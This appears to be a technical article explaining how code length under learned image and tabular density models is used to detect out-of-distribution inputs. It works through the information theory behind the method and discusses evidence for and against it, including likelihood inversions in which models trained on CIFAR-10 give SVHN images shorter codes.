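# Code length under a learned density as a detector of out-of-distribution inputs

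## Code lengths, densities and the models that supply them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data (in-distribution) or from somewhere else. It matters because a model that performs well on familiar inputs may fail on unfamiliar ones. For example, rotating a handwritten digit can make a neural network confidently misclassify it. An old proposal for detecting such inputs uses an idea from data compression. A separate model learns how probable each input is, and this probability determines a code length, the number of bits an efficient compressor would use for the input. Less probable inputs have longer codes, so the method treats a long code as a sign that the input is OOD.

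Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on the proposal in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which reported that several kinds of image model give some unfamiliar images shorter codes than the images they were trained on. Researchers still disagree about why this happens. To understand the disagreement, readers need some information theory and a basic understanding of what the models compute.

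### From probabilities to code lengths

A code gives each possible message a string of bits, its codeword. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a receiver can split a stream of codewords without any separators, and the code is a prefix code. Short codewords are a scarce resource in such a code. A codeword of length ℓ rules out every longer string that starts with it, and those make up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of all long strings. No two codewords rule out the same string, so the fractions cannot add up to more than 1:

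Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it, some prefix code has exactly those lengths.

Suppose a source produces message x with probability q(x), and we want the code lengths ℓ(x) that minimize the average, Σ q(x) ℓ(x). Let p(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x)). By the Kraft inequality, the p(x) add up to at most 1, so choosing a code amounts to choosing probabilities. The average length becomes −Σ q(x) log₂ p(x), whereas p = q would give −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x). The first average minus the second is Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)). Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, setting t = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over q shows that this difference is never negative. It is zero only when p = q, so the ideal code length for a message of probability q(x) is −log₂ q(x).

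Real codewords contain whole numbers of bits, so ideal lengths have to be rounded up. Rounding up keeps the code within the Kraft limit and adds less than one bit per message, which is trivial for a message as long as an image. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald drops the rounding and treats code lengths and probabilities as two ways of expressing the same thing. Under that convention, the code length of an input x under a model p is −log₂ p(x), also called its surprisal, whether or not anyone builds the code. The likelihood of the input is p(x), so inputs with higher likelihood have shorter codes.

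In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon gives the example of a source that sends the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have the ideal lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. These lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality with equality, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 2/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for a code that ignores the frequencies.

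Three quantities describe what happens when this code meets other sources. The entropy of a source, H(q) = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x), is its average code length under the best code for it. The cross-entropy, H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) log₂ p(x), is its average code length under a code built for p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = H(q, p) − H(q), is the number of extra bits that the wrong code costs on average. Here are four sources, all encoded with Shannon's codewords:

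| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Entropy | Average code length | Extra bits (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.625 | 0.875 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The code wastes more bits on the source in the last row, which sends only A, than on any other source in the table, yet that source's messages have the shortest codes. Average code length is entropy plus KL divergence, so a source with low enough entropy can have a short average code length even when it is badly mismatched to the code.

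### What training minimises

Training an image model sets its parameters to maximise the probability of N training examples, which is the same as minimising their average code length, −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₙ). With enough examples, this average approaches the cross-entropy H(q, p), where q is now the unknown source of the training data. Since H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p) and the parameters do not affect H(q), maximum-likelihood training reduces the KL divergence, as Nalisnick and colleagues explain. It is therefore a search for the best compressor of the training source that the model's architecture allows.

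That sum includes no inputs from any other source. Other inputs matter only indirectly, because the model's probabilities must add up to 1, so probability assigned to images like the training data cannot also be assigned to other inputs.

### Densities and grids

Many image models treat pixel values as continuous numbers and supply a probability density. The density at a single point is not a probability, and it can exceed 1; only its integral over a region is a probability. To get a code length one needs a grid. Cut each of the D axes into steps of width d. The cell around x has volume d^D and, if the density is smooth and the steps are fine, holds a probability of about p(x) d^D. The code length of the cell is then about

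−log₂ p(x) − D log₂ d

In *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding*, Ho, Lohn and Abbeel (2019) describe the negative log density plus the bits of precision as a code length. Halving the discretization step adds one bit per dimension.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so D = 3,072. If the values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, the step width is 1 and the second term is zero. Rescaling the values to lie between 0 and 1 makes the step width 1/256 and the second term 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits. An image with a code length of 10,000 bits then has −log₂ p(x) = −14,576, which is negative because it leaves out the second term. That term is the same for every image of this size, so leaving it out does not change which of two images has the longer code.

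Stored images have whole-number pixel values, so a density model can put ever narrower spikes of density on those numbers and raise its apparent likelihood without limit, even on test images, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. The usual remedy is dequantization, which adds random noise u between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. Let P(x) be the model's total probability for the unit cell that starts at x. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of −log₂ p(x + u) over the noise is at least −log₂ P(x). The score on noisy data is therefore an upper bound on a discrete code length. Spikes no longer help because, as *Flow++* (2019) explains, the likelihood of a discrete model caps the training objective.

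### Bits per dimension

Total code lengths are hard to compare across image sizes, so researchers divide them by the number of values in the input and report bits per dimension. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) reports 8.00 bits per dimension for a model that treats all 256 values as equally likely, 4.70 for a multivariate Gaussian and 3.14 for its own PixelCNN. The PixelCNN therefore needs about 9,650 bits for a whole image, against 24,576 uncompressed. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) later reported 2.50 bits per dimension, or 7,680 bits per image.

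A small difference in bits per dimension corresponds to a large ratio between likelihoods. A gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, so one likelihood is more than a billion times the other.

A model can also achieve a short average code length on familiar images while placing nearly all its probability elsewhere. Theis and colleagues mix a good model with a bad one, such as white noise, so that 99 per cent of the mixture's samples come from the bad model. The mixture still gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it, so no code grows by more than log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, or 0.002 bits per dimension.

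### Four families of model

**Autoregressive models** put the values of an image in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_D | x₁, …, x_(D−1))

The PixelCNN of van den Oord and colleagues goes through an image row by row and, within each pixel, from red to green to blue. At each step the network outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. These probabilities sum to 1 at every step, so their product sums to 1 over all possible images. The code length is therefore exact without a grid correction, and it is a sum of 3,072 terms that one can inspect individually. Most language models have the same structure, with fragments of text in place of pixel values.

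**Normalizing flows** use an invertible function f that maps an image x to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, where z has a simple known density p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image:

log₂ p(x) = log₂ p_z(f(x)) + log₂ |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. In one dimension, if f stretches a short interval to twice its length, the density there is twice the density at the matching point z. A general determinant in 3,072 dimensions takes a lot of computation, so designers build f from layers whose determinants are easy to compute. A coupling layer copies half the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, so its log determinant is the sum of the log scales. Glow, the flow that appears most often in the OOD literature, adds learned invertible mixing of the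 channels between such layers. The density is exact, but for stored images it still gives only a bound on the discrete code length, through dequantization. Interest in flows fell around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion models overtook them, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), and returned in 2025 with TARFlow, a transformer-based flow from Apple. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) still names exact likelihood as the key benefit of flows.

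**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) start from a hidden variable z with a simple distribution p(z) and a decoder network that supplies p(x | z). The likelihood is the integral of p(x | z) p(z) over all z, which is out of reach in practice. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies a distribution e(z | x) over the hidden values that might have produced x, and this yields an upper bound on the code length:

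−log₂ p(x) ≤ average over e(z | x) of [ log₂ e(z | x) − log₂ p(x | z) − log₂ p(z) ]

The right-hand side is the negative of the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Ho and colleagues note that it exceeds the true code length by the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the model's true posterior. This excess can vary from image to image, so a long code from a VAE may mean that the image is improbable under the model, or only that the encoder approximates the posterior poorly for that image.

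**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise that a fixed process adds to an image in many small steps. One way to get a likelihood is to sum a term for each denoising step into a variational bound, much as for a VAE. The other is to turn the trained denoiser into a differential equation that carries an image smoothly to noise, which makes the model a continuous flow with its own density. Computing that density takes a numerical solver and a randomised estimate of how the equation stretches volume, so the result has some error. *StAD* (2026) compares a faster estimator with the standard one and finds that mean code lengths on CIFAR-10 differ by about 0.02 bits per dimension, or some 60 bits per image, with further scatter between individual images. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) reports the likelihood and the bound in separate columns, but many published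 figures are bounds. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) lists DDPM at no more than 3.70 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and Score SDE at no more than 2.99.

### Detection as a threshold test

An OOD detector computes a score S(x) for each input and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. In the simplest proposal, the score is the code length. The operator can set the threshold from in-distribution data alone, for instance so that only 5 per cent of held-out familiar images exceed it. The share of unfamiliar images the detector catches depends on where they come from, which the operator usually does not know in advance.

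To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. For example, if three familiar images have code lengths of 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 bits per dimension and three unfamiliar ones have 3.3, 3.7 and 3.9, the unfamiliar image has the longer code in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score in-distribution inputs higher than OOD ones, so a detector at 0.1 would be as good as one at 0.9 for someone who knew beforehand to flip the sign of the score.

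Papers often report a second metric, FPR@95, which is the error rate on one class of input when the threshold classifies 95 per cent of the other class correctly. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports both metrics, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other image sets as the unfamiliar data.

Five image sets recur in this literature:

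| Image set | Content | Usual size | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Reduced to 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| FashionMNIST | Items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |

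A flow or VAE with a fixed input size can only score images of that size, so researchers pair datasets with the same image size, such as CIFAR-10 or CelebA with SVHN, and FashionMNIST with MNIST.

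## The case that a long code marks an unusual input

One of the oldest arguments for treating long codes as a sign of novelty comes from sensory physiology. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) proposed, among other ideas, that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode incoming signals to reduce redundancy, the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused, while losing little information. He compared a relay to an editor who asks whether each item is news.

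A code can cut redundancy only if it fits the frequencies of the messages, so Barlow measured the information in a message by its ideal code length. A system that codes its inputs efficiently must therefore hold their probabilities in some form, and it needs those same probabilities to recognise an unusual input. *Unsupervised Learning* (Barlow, 1989) argues that the regularities in past messages supply a model of "what usually happens", and that an automatic comparison with this model exposes unexpected discrepancies at once.

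The comparison is easiest when the elements of the code are statistically independent. The probability of an input is then the product of the probabilities of its elements, so its code length is the sum of their code lengths. In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow et al. (1989) looked for codes whose elements are close to independent, for example by repeatedly recoding pairs and triples of bits in a 7-bit code for keyboard characters.

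Barlow (2001) later qualified the argument in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, maintaining that detecting novelty requires the probability of an input but that a compressed code makes this probability hard to estimate. In a compact code, each input activates many neurons and each neuron responds to many inputs, so no single neuron's activity shows how often a particular input occurs. An estimate has to combine the activity counts of neurons that also respond to other inputs. A correction can remove the resulting average error, but not the added variance. In a simple model, reliable frequency estimates for R different inputs took about R elements, although log₂ R are enough to give each input its own label. For 1,024 inputs, that is roughly 1,024 elements rather than 10.

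This reservation applies to a system that has only the compressed output. If every output has the same number of neurons, the system can't read a code length from the output. A density model can still calculate one, because it computes p(x) before any codeword exists.

### Prediction errors as a novelty signal

In predictive coding, a theory of how the cortex works, the brain constantly predicts its own input, and dedicated neurons signal the errors. Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, tested whether those errors could also signal novelty. Their simplest network predicts each pixel of an image x from a weighted sum of the other pixels plus a constant. Its total error, or energy, is

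E(x) = ½ ‖x − Wx − ν‖²

where W holds the weights, ν holds the constants, and the diagonal of W is zero so that no pixel can predict itself. Training lowers E on a set of images. In the test, the network receives one image from that set and one new image, and its answer counts as correct if the new image has the higher energy.

People are very good at this task. In a 1973 experiment, participants who had viewed 10,000 pictures could pick the familiar one out of a pair 83 per cent of the time. The predictive-coding network matched human performance on small greyscale photographs. On artificial patterns with independent pixels, other models such as autoencoders and Hopfield networks also did well, but when the pixels were correlated, as they are in photographs, their accuracy fell towards chance as the number of patterns grew. The predictive-coding network stayed accurate because its trained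 energy is a squared distance from the average image, rescaled according to the correlations in the training set, so a deviation that breaks the usual correlations raises the energy more than an equally large one that fits them.

This is suggestive but indirect evidence about code length. Only a variant that stores the correlations explicitly has an energy equal to the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian. Most of the tests also drew the seen and unseen images from the same source, so they measured memory for particular images. In an experiment closer to OOD detection, Li and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 100 images of handwritten 4s. Errors in the bottom layer clearly separated those images from new 4s. Errors in the top layer barely separated them but were high for 5s, which is how an OOD detector should behave.

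Autoencoders, which compress an input through a narrow middle layer and then try to reconstruct it, rest on a similar intuition. A network trained to compress familiar images should compress other images badly, so *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes reconstruction error as a measure of novelty. This error is only part of a code length because it omits the bits needed to describe the middle layer's state.

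### Why a threshold on density

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Christopher Bishop, 1994) applied the idea to neural networks used in industry. Companies hesitated to rely on them because it was hard to show that they would stay reliable in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of errors. Bishop proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and rejecting any new input where that density is low. He demonstrated the method on a network that monitored the flow of oil through pipelines.

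Under one assumption about the unusual inputs, no other test does better. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests. Let familiar inputs have density h₀ and unusual inputs density h₁. A test is a region of input space in which the detector flags everything. Write P₀(A) for the share of familiar inputs that fall in region A, which is the false-alarm rate, and P₁(A) for the share of unusual inputs that fall there, which is the detection rate. Let A contain the inputs for which h₁(x) > t h₀(x), for some positive number t, and let B be any other region whose false-alarm rate is no higher. Inputs that lie in both regions cancel out of the comparison. Where only A flags, h₁ is greater than t h₀, and where only B flags, it is not. Therefore

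P₁(A) − P₁(B) ≥ t [P₀(A) − P₀(B)] ≥ 0

and B cannot catch more than A. Now suppose that unusual inputs are spread evenly over the input space, so that h₁ is a constant c. The condition for flagging becomes h₀(x) < c/t, which is the same as −log₂ h₀(x) > log₂(t/c). The most powerful test is then a threshold on code length.

Shannon's four-letter source produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A test that flags C and D, the two letters with 3-bit codewords, raises a false alarm on a quarter of familiar messages. If unusual messages use all four letters equally often, the test catches half of them. Flagging B instead raises as many false alarms but catches only a quarter of the unusual messages.

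For digital images, a counting argument gives a stronger guarantee. By the Kraft inequality, at most 2^L inputs can have codes of L bits or fewer. There are 2^24,576 possible 32 by 32 pixel colour images, so at most a fraction 2^(−14,926) of them can have codes of 9,650 bits or fewer, the PixelCNN's average on CIFAR-10. An image chosen at random from these will practically never have a code that short, however badly trained the model is. But almost all of these images look like static, and an operator has more reason to worry about photographs of the wrong subject.

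The same threshold is optimal whenever the ratio h₁/h₀ rises as h₀ falls, even if unusual readings are not evenly spread. This happens, for example, when familiar readings follow a bell curve and unusual ones follow a wider bell curve with the same centre. If the unusual readings follow a narrower curve, the ratio is highest at the centre, where codes are shortest, so the threshold flags the wrong inputs.

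Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, derive the optimality result but criticize the assumption behind it. They warn that a density threshold can perform arbitrarily badly when unusual inputs are far from evenly spread and overlap with familiar ones. Their alternative uses an unlabelled sample in which a fraction π of the inputs are unusual. The density of that mixture divided by h₀ is (1 − π) + π h₁/h₀, which ranks inputs exactly as h₁/h₀ does. A classifier trained to distinguish the mixture from familiar data can therefore approximate the best test for whatever unusual inputs the sample contains. The method works only if the sample already contains such inputs, and it is harder in practice when they are few. Much of the appeal of a density threshold is that it can be used before any unusual inputs arrive.

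### From code length to tail probability

A code length of 7 bits means little until one knows how long familiar codes usually are. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, supply the missing scale. They compute the surprisal s of an observation and then ask how often an observation from the same distribution would have a surprisal at least that large:

p = Pr(S ≥ s)

Flagging every observation whose tail probability p is at most α gives a false-alarm rate of at most α when all the data come from the assumed distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, an observation y has p = 2[1 − Φ(|y − μ|/σ)], where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

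Suppose the temperature of a storeroom, recorded to the nearest degree, is normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 2. The code lengths and tail probabilities are then approximately as follows:

| Reading | Code length in bits | Tail probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.33 | 1 |
| 22 | 3.05 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 6.83 | 0.012 |
| 26 | 8.82 | 0.003 |

At α = 0.01 the detector flags 26 but not 25. Recording tenths of a degree would add log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to every code length and leave the tail probabilities unchanged. (Changes of scale that stretch some parts of the range more than others can alter the ranking, an objection that critics of density scores press hard.)

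The distribution is rarely known exactly, and Hyndman and Frazier show how much error the method can tolerate. In their simplest version, p is the share of observed surprisals at least as large as the one being tested. Only ranks matter, so the model's probabilities can be badly wrong as long as it ranks the least likely observations correctly. The number of observations also limits precision. As a rough guide, at least ten should lie beyond the threshold, which means 1,000 observations for α = 0.01. With fewer, they fit the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve from extreme value theory, to the largest surprisals.

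Density has an advantage over distance when familiar data form several clusters. In one simulation, 990 observations came from two bell curves centred on −4 and 4, and ten anomalies lay in the gap between them. Each method was set to flag about 1 per cent of the data. A rule based on distance from the median found none of the anomalies, because they lay close to the median. The local outlier factor, which compares the crowding around each point with that around its neighbours, found 51 per cent. Surprisals from a fitted two-cluster model found 87 per cent using ranks alone and 96 per cent using the Pareto curve. In records of 2,097 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, surprisals picked out three eruptions that lasted about three minutes and were followed by waits of about an hour, a rare combination even though neither figure is extreme on its own.

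The guarantee for ranks fails when the model puts the low-density regions in the wrong place, for instance by fitting a single bell curve to data with two clusters. Hyndman and Frazier expect ordinary exploratory analysis to reveal such mistakes, which is reasonable for two columns of numbers but much less so for 3,072 pixel values. Their framework also defines an anomaly as an observation of low probability, so a long code marks an anomaly almost by definition. It does not follow that inputs from another source have long codes, which has to be tested empirically.

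### What the position predicts

In its strongest form, the position makes three predictions that experiments can test.

The first is that inputs from other sources have longer codes on average. Let q be the familiar source, r another source and p the model. Average code length is entropy plus KL divergence, so the average for r minus the average for q is

[H(r) − H(q)] + [KL(r‖p) − KL(q‖p)]

Training makes KL(q‖p) small. If the two sources have equal entropy, the difference in expected code length is positive whenever r matches the model worse than q does. If r has lower entropy, the prediction holds only when the mismatch adds more to the code length than the lower entropy removes. A defender can argue that it usually does, since a good model exploits thousands of small regularities in the familiar data, and an unfamiliar input's code gets longer with each one it breaks.

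The second prediction is that better density models make better detectors, because a model that assigns more probability to familiar inputs has less left for other inputs. On a fixed pair of datasets, models that encode held-out familiar data in fewer bits per dimension should have higher AUROCs.

Third, the shortest codes should belong to the most ordinary inputs, because the test is one-sided. In the storeroom example, the most probable reading has a tail probability of 1, and no code can be suspiciously short.

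On some pairs of datasets, the image models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested fail the first prediction.

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) discusses a different kind of excess code length. It considers a system that predicts a target y, such as a label, from an input x, and measures how many extra bits the targets need when the environment changes. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them and gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on ordinary photographs. Each label then takes 0.15 bits. On photographs where the background suggests the wrong animal, the correct label might get a probability of 0.1 and take 3.32 bits, an excess of 3.17 bits. The total excess grows in proportion to the number of such photographs. Dittrich and Kinne call it an "exception tax" and argue that it favours representations that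 rely on stable features. It measures how robust the classifier's predictions are, and computing it requires the correct labels. The code length of the photograph itself can be computed without labels, and could be long or short whether or not the background is misleading.

### Where long codes do mark anomalies

The best evidence for this position comes from tabular data, such as medical measurements or transaction records, where each input is a row of perhaps a few dozen numbers. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran the plain likelihood test on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly-detection problems. They trained NICE, a simple normalizing flow, on half the normal rows in each dataset, then scored the remaining normal rows and the anomalies.

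The flow had a mean AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods; the runner-up, a recent deep-learning method, reached 0.836. The flow was among the top two on 40 per cent of the datasets. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the 13 competitors also fell below 0.5. The one-sided test also did better overall than a typicality test, which also flags unusually short codes.

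The study's main claim, that no tabular dataset shows the "counterintuitive" behaviour known from images, depends on a demanding definition. Most competitors must beat the flow, and even the smallest of their winning margins must exceed a set threshold. That threshold was at least 0.3 in the main analysis, but no competitor beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any tabular dataset, so no dataset could have met the definition. The count of AUROCs below 0.5 is more informative, and one in 47 is still strong evidence that a long code marks an unusual input. However, Kim and colleagues chose every method's settings, including the flow's, to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, which an operator without labelled anomalies could not do.

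The evidence for the second prediction was weaker. RealNVP is a more flexible flow than NICE but did worse on every overall measure, and a third flow, MAF, did worse than NICE on five of the seven datasets where its training was stable. But a more flexible architecture does not always give familiar data shorter codes, so a proper test would compare AUROC with code length on held-out data.

Kim and colleagues offer two reasons why tables are easier than images. One is that the columns of a table are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. To measure this, they estimated how many dimensions each dataset effectively varies in and divided that by the number of values per input. The ratio was at most 2 per cent for four standard image sets and 39 to 81 per cent for four tabular examples. Among the 28 tabular datasets where the flow failed to make the top two, 82 per cent had a ratio below 50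 per cent, but without the same figure for the other 19, this is weak evidence that low ratios go with failure.

The other reason is the number of dimensions, and here a simple calculation helps. Suppose that each of d independent dimensions adds an average of δ bits to the gap between unfamiliar and familiar code lengths, and that code lengths within each source vary by σ bits per dimension. The total gap is dδ, while the spread grows only with the square root of d. With roughly normal totals,

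AUROC ≈ Φ(δ√d / (σ√2))

If δ is −0.1σ, a slight tendency in the wrong direction, the AUROC is 0.38 with 20 dimensions and below 0.0001 with 3,072. If δ is +0.1σ, it is 0.62 with 20 dimensions and above 0.9999 with 3,072.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. They used independent component analysis to re-express images as a chosen number of roughly independent values, then trained a flow on those values. With CelebA faces as the familiar data and SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC rose from 0.12 to 0.47 as the number of components fell from 1,024 to 30. With the roles swapped, it fell from 0.998 to 0.948. Reducing the dimension moved both results towards 0.5 without changing which source had the shorter codes. Low dimension can therefore explain why errors on tabular data are mild, but not why the flow ranks anomalies correctly on 46 of the 47 datasets. Those correct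 rankings require the anomalies to lie mostly where familiar data are sparse, as the position assumes.

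## Image models that give unfamiliar images shorter codes

If a long code marks an unusual image, a model should assign longer codes to images from a source outside its training data than to new images from its training source. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by training Glow on one image set and measuring its average code length on test images from that set and from another set with images of the same size. Their version of Glow was small enough to fit on one graphics card, but it compressed CIFAR-10 nearly as well as the full-sized original (3.46 versus 3.35 bits per dimension).

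### The 2018 measurements

| Glow trained on | Images encoded | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
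| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

A model trained only on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 encodes an SVHN house number in about 3,300 fewer bits than a new CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on clothing encodes a handwritten MNIST digit in about 880 fewer bits than a new clothing image. This reversal of the expected order is a likelihood inversion. The histograms show the whole SVHN and MNIST distributions shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not have caused it. Overfitting is also too small to explain it, because the gap between training and test images from CIFAR-10 is only 0.078 bits per dimension, or 240 bits per image.

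The table also shows that the CIFAR-10 model is a poor code for house numbers. A Glow trained on SVHN encodes the same images in 0.332 fewer bits per dimension, so the CIFAR-10 model uses at least 1,000 or so more bits per image than necessary. The mismatch that the long-code argument relies on is therefore real, but its effect is much smaller than that of whatever makes the codes for house numbers short.

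The effect also appeared with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA faces gave SVHN shorter codes than faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave much shorter codes to SVHN than to ImageNet images, and modestly shorter codes to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes). PixelCNNs and VAEs both showed the inversion when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. Because a PixelCNN's code lengths are exact, the inversion can't be an artefact of bounds or of continuous densities.

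When the training and test datasets are swapped, the unfamiliar images get longer codes, as detection requires. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 longer codes than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST longer codes than MNIST.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested artificial images. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform grey image with every value at 128 took 0.589 bits per dimension, or about 1,800 bits in total, far less than any of the averages in the table. Random noise took 15.773 bits per dimension, nearly twice the 8 of an uncompressed image. Under the FashionMNIST model, an all-black image took 0.339 and noise took 8.686. Both models therefore give noise long codes, but they give their shortest codes to blank images, which neither training set is likely to contain.

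Two simple remedies failed. Stopping training early did not help, because SVHN had the shorter codes throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows that started from different random weights did not help either, but this result is less informative than it looks. The average of five likelihoods is at least a fifth of the largest, so the combined code for any image is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, longer than the shortest of the five. Averaging could therefore have fixed the ranking only if all five models had already given SVHN long codes.

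### Is the volume term to blame?

For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues separately plotted the two parts of the log density, which are the log density of the latent point z and the log determinant, or volume term. The latent density was mostly as expected, slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, and this larger difference gave SVHN the higher total log density.

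One reason to suspect the volume term was that maximum-likelihood training rewards a flow for stretching space around the training images, making z sensitive to small changes in the input. Much earlier work on neural networks had penalised this sensitivity, on the grounds that small changes are usually noise.

To test the suspicion, they trained a constant-volume Glow. Its coupling layers keep the shift but drop the scale, so they move points without changing volume. The layers that mix colour channels still change the volume, but by the same factor for every image, so the volume term doesn't affect comparisons between images. SVHN images still had shorter codes than the CIFAR-10 training images.

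With the volume term fixed, the order of the two datasets depends only on the latent density, which for a standard Gaussian is determined by the distance of z from the origin. The constant-volume model must therefore place house numbers closer to the origin than photographs, whereas the ordinary Glow places them slightly further away. The contributions of the two terms depend on the architecture, but their sum gives SVHN shorter codes in both models, so the volume term alone can't explain the result.

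### The variance calculation

The constant-volume model is also simple enough to analyse. Let q be the training source, r the other source and p the model. Images from r get shorter codes on average than images from q when the mean of log p(x) is higher over r than over q. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference between these two means in four steps.

First, they replaced log p by a quadratic function around a point x₀:

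log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log density at x₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature.

Second, they averaged this over each source and subtracted. The constant log p(x₀) cancels, which leaves

gᵀ(μ_r − μ_q) + ½ Tr[H (Σ_r − Σ_q)]

where μ is the mean of a source, Σ holds its variances and covariances around x₀, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix.

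Third, they assumed that both sources have the mean x₀, which removes the first term. This is roughly true for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose average images differ by less than 38 at every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

Fourth, they worked out H for the constant-volume Glow. The volume term is the same for every image and has no curvature, so only the Gaussian latent density contributes. If the covariances between different pixel values are ignored, the difference becomes

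−(1/2s²) Σ_c α_c² (V_r,c − V_q,c)

where s² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, α_c depends only on the weights of the channel-mixing layers, and V_c is the variance of colour channel c, added up over the 1,024 pixel positions. With pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the variances are:

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN minus CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | −12.3 |
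| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | −6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | −14.5 |

SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel. The minus sign in front of the formula turns these into positive contributions, and the total is

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2s²

Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts shorter codes for SVHN whatever weights the model has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance.

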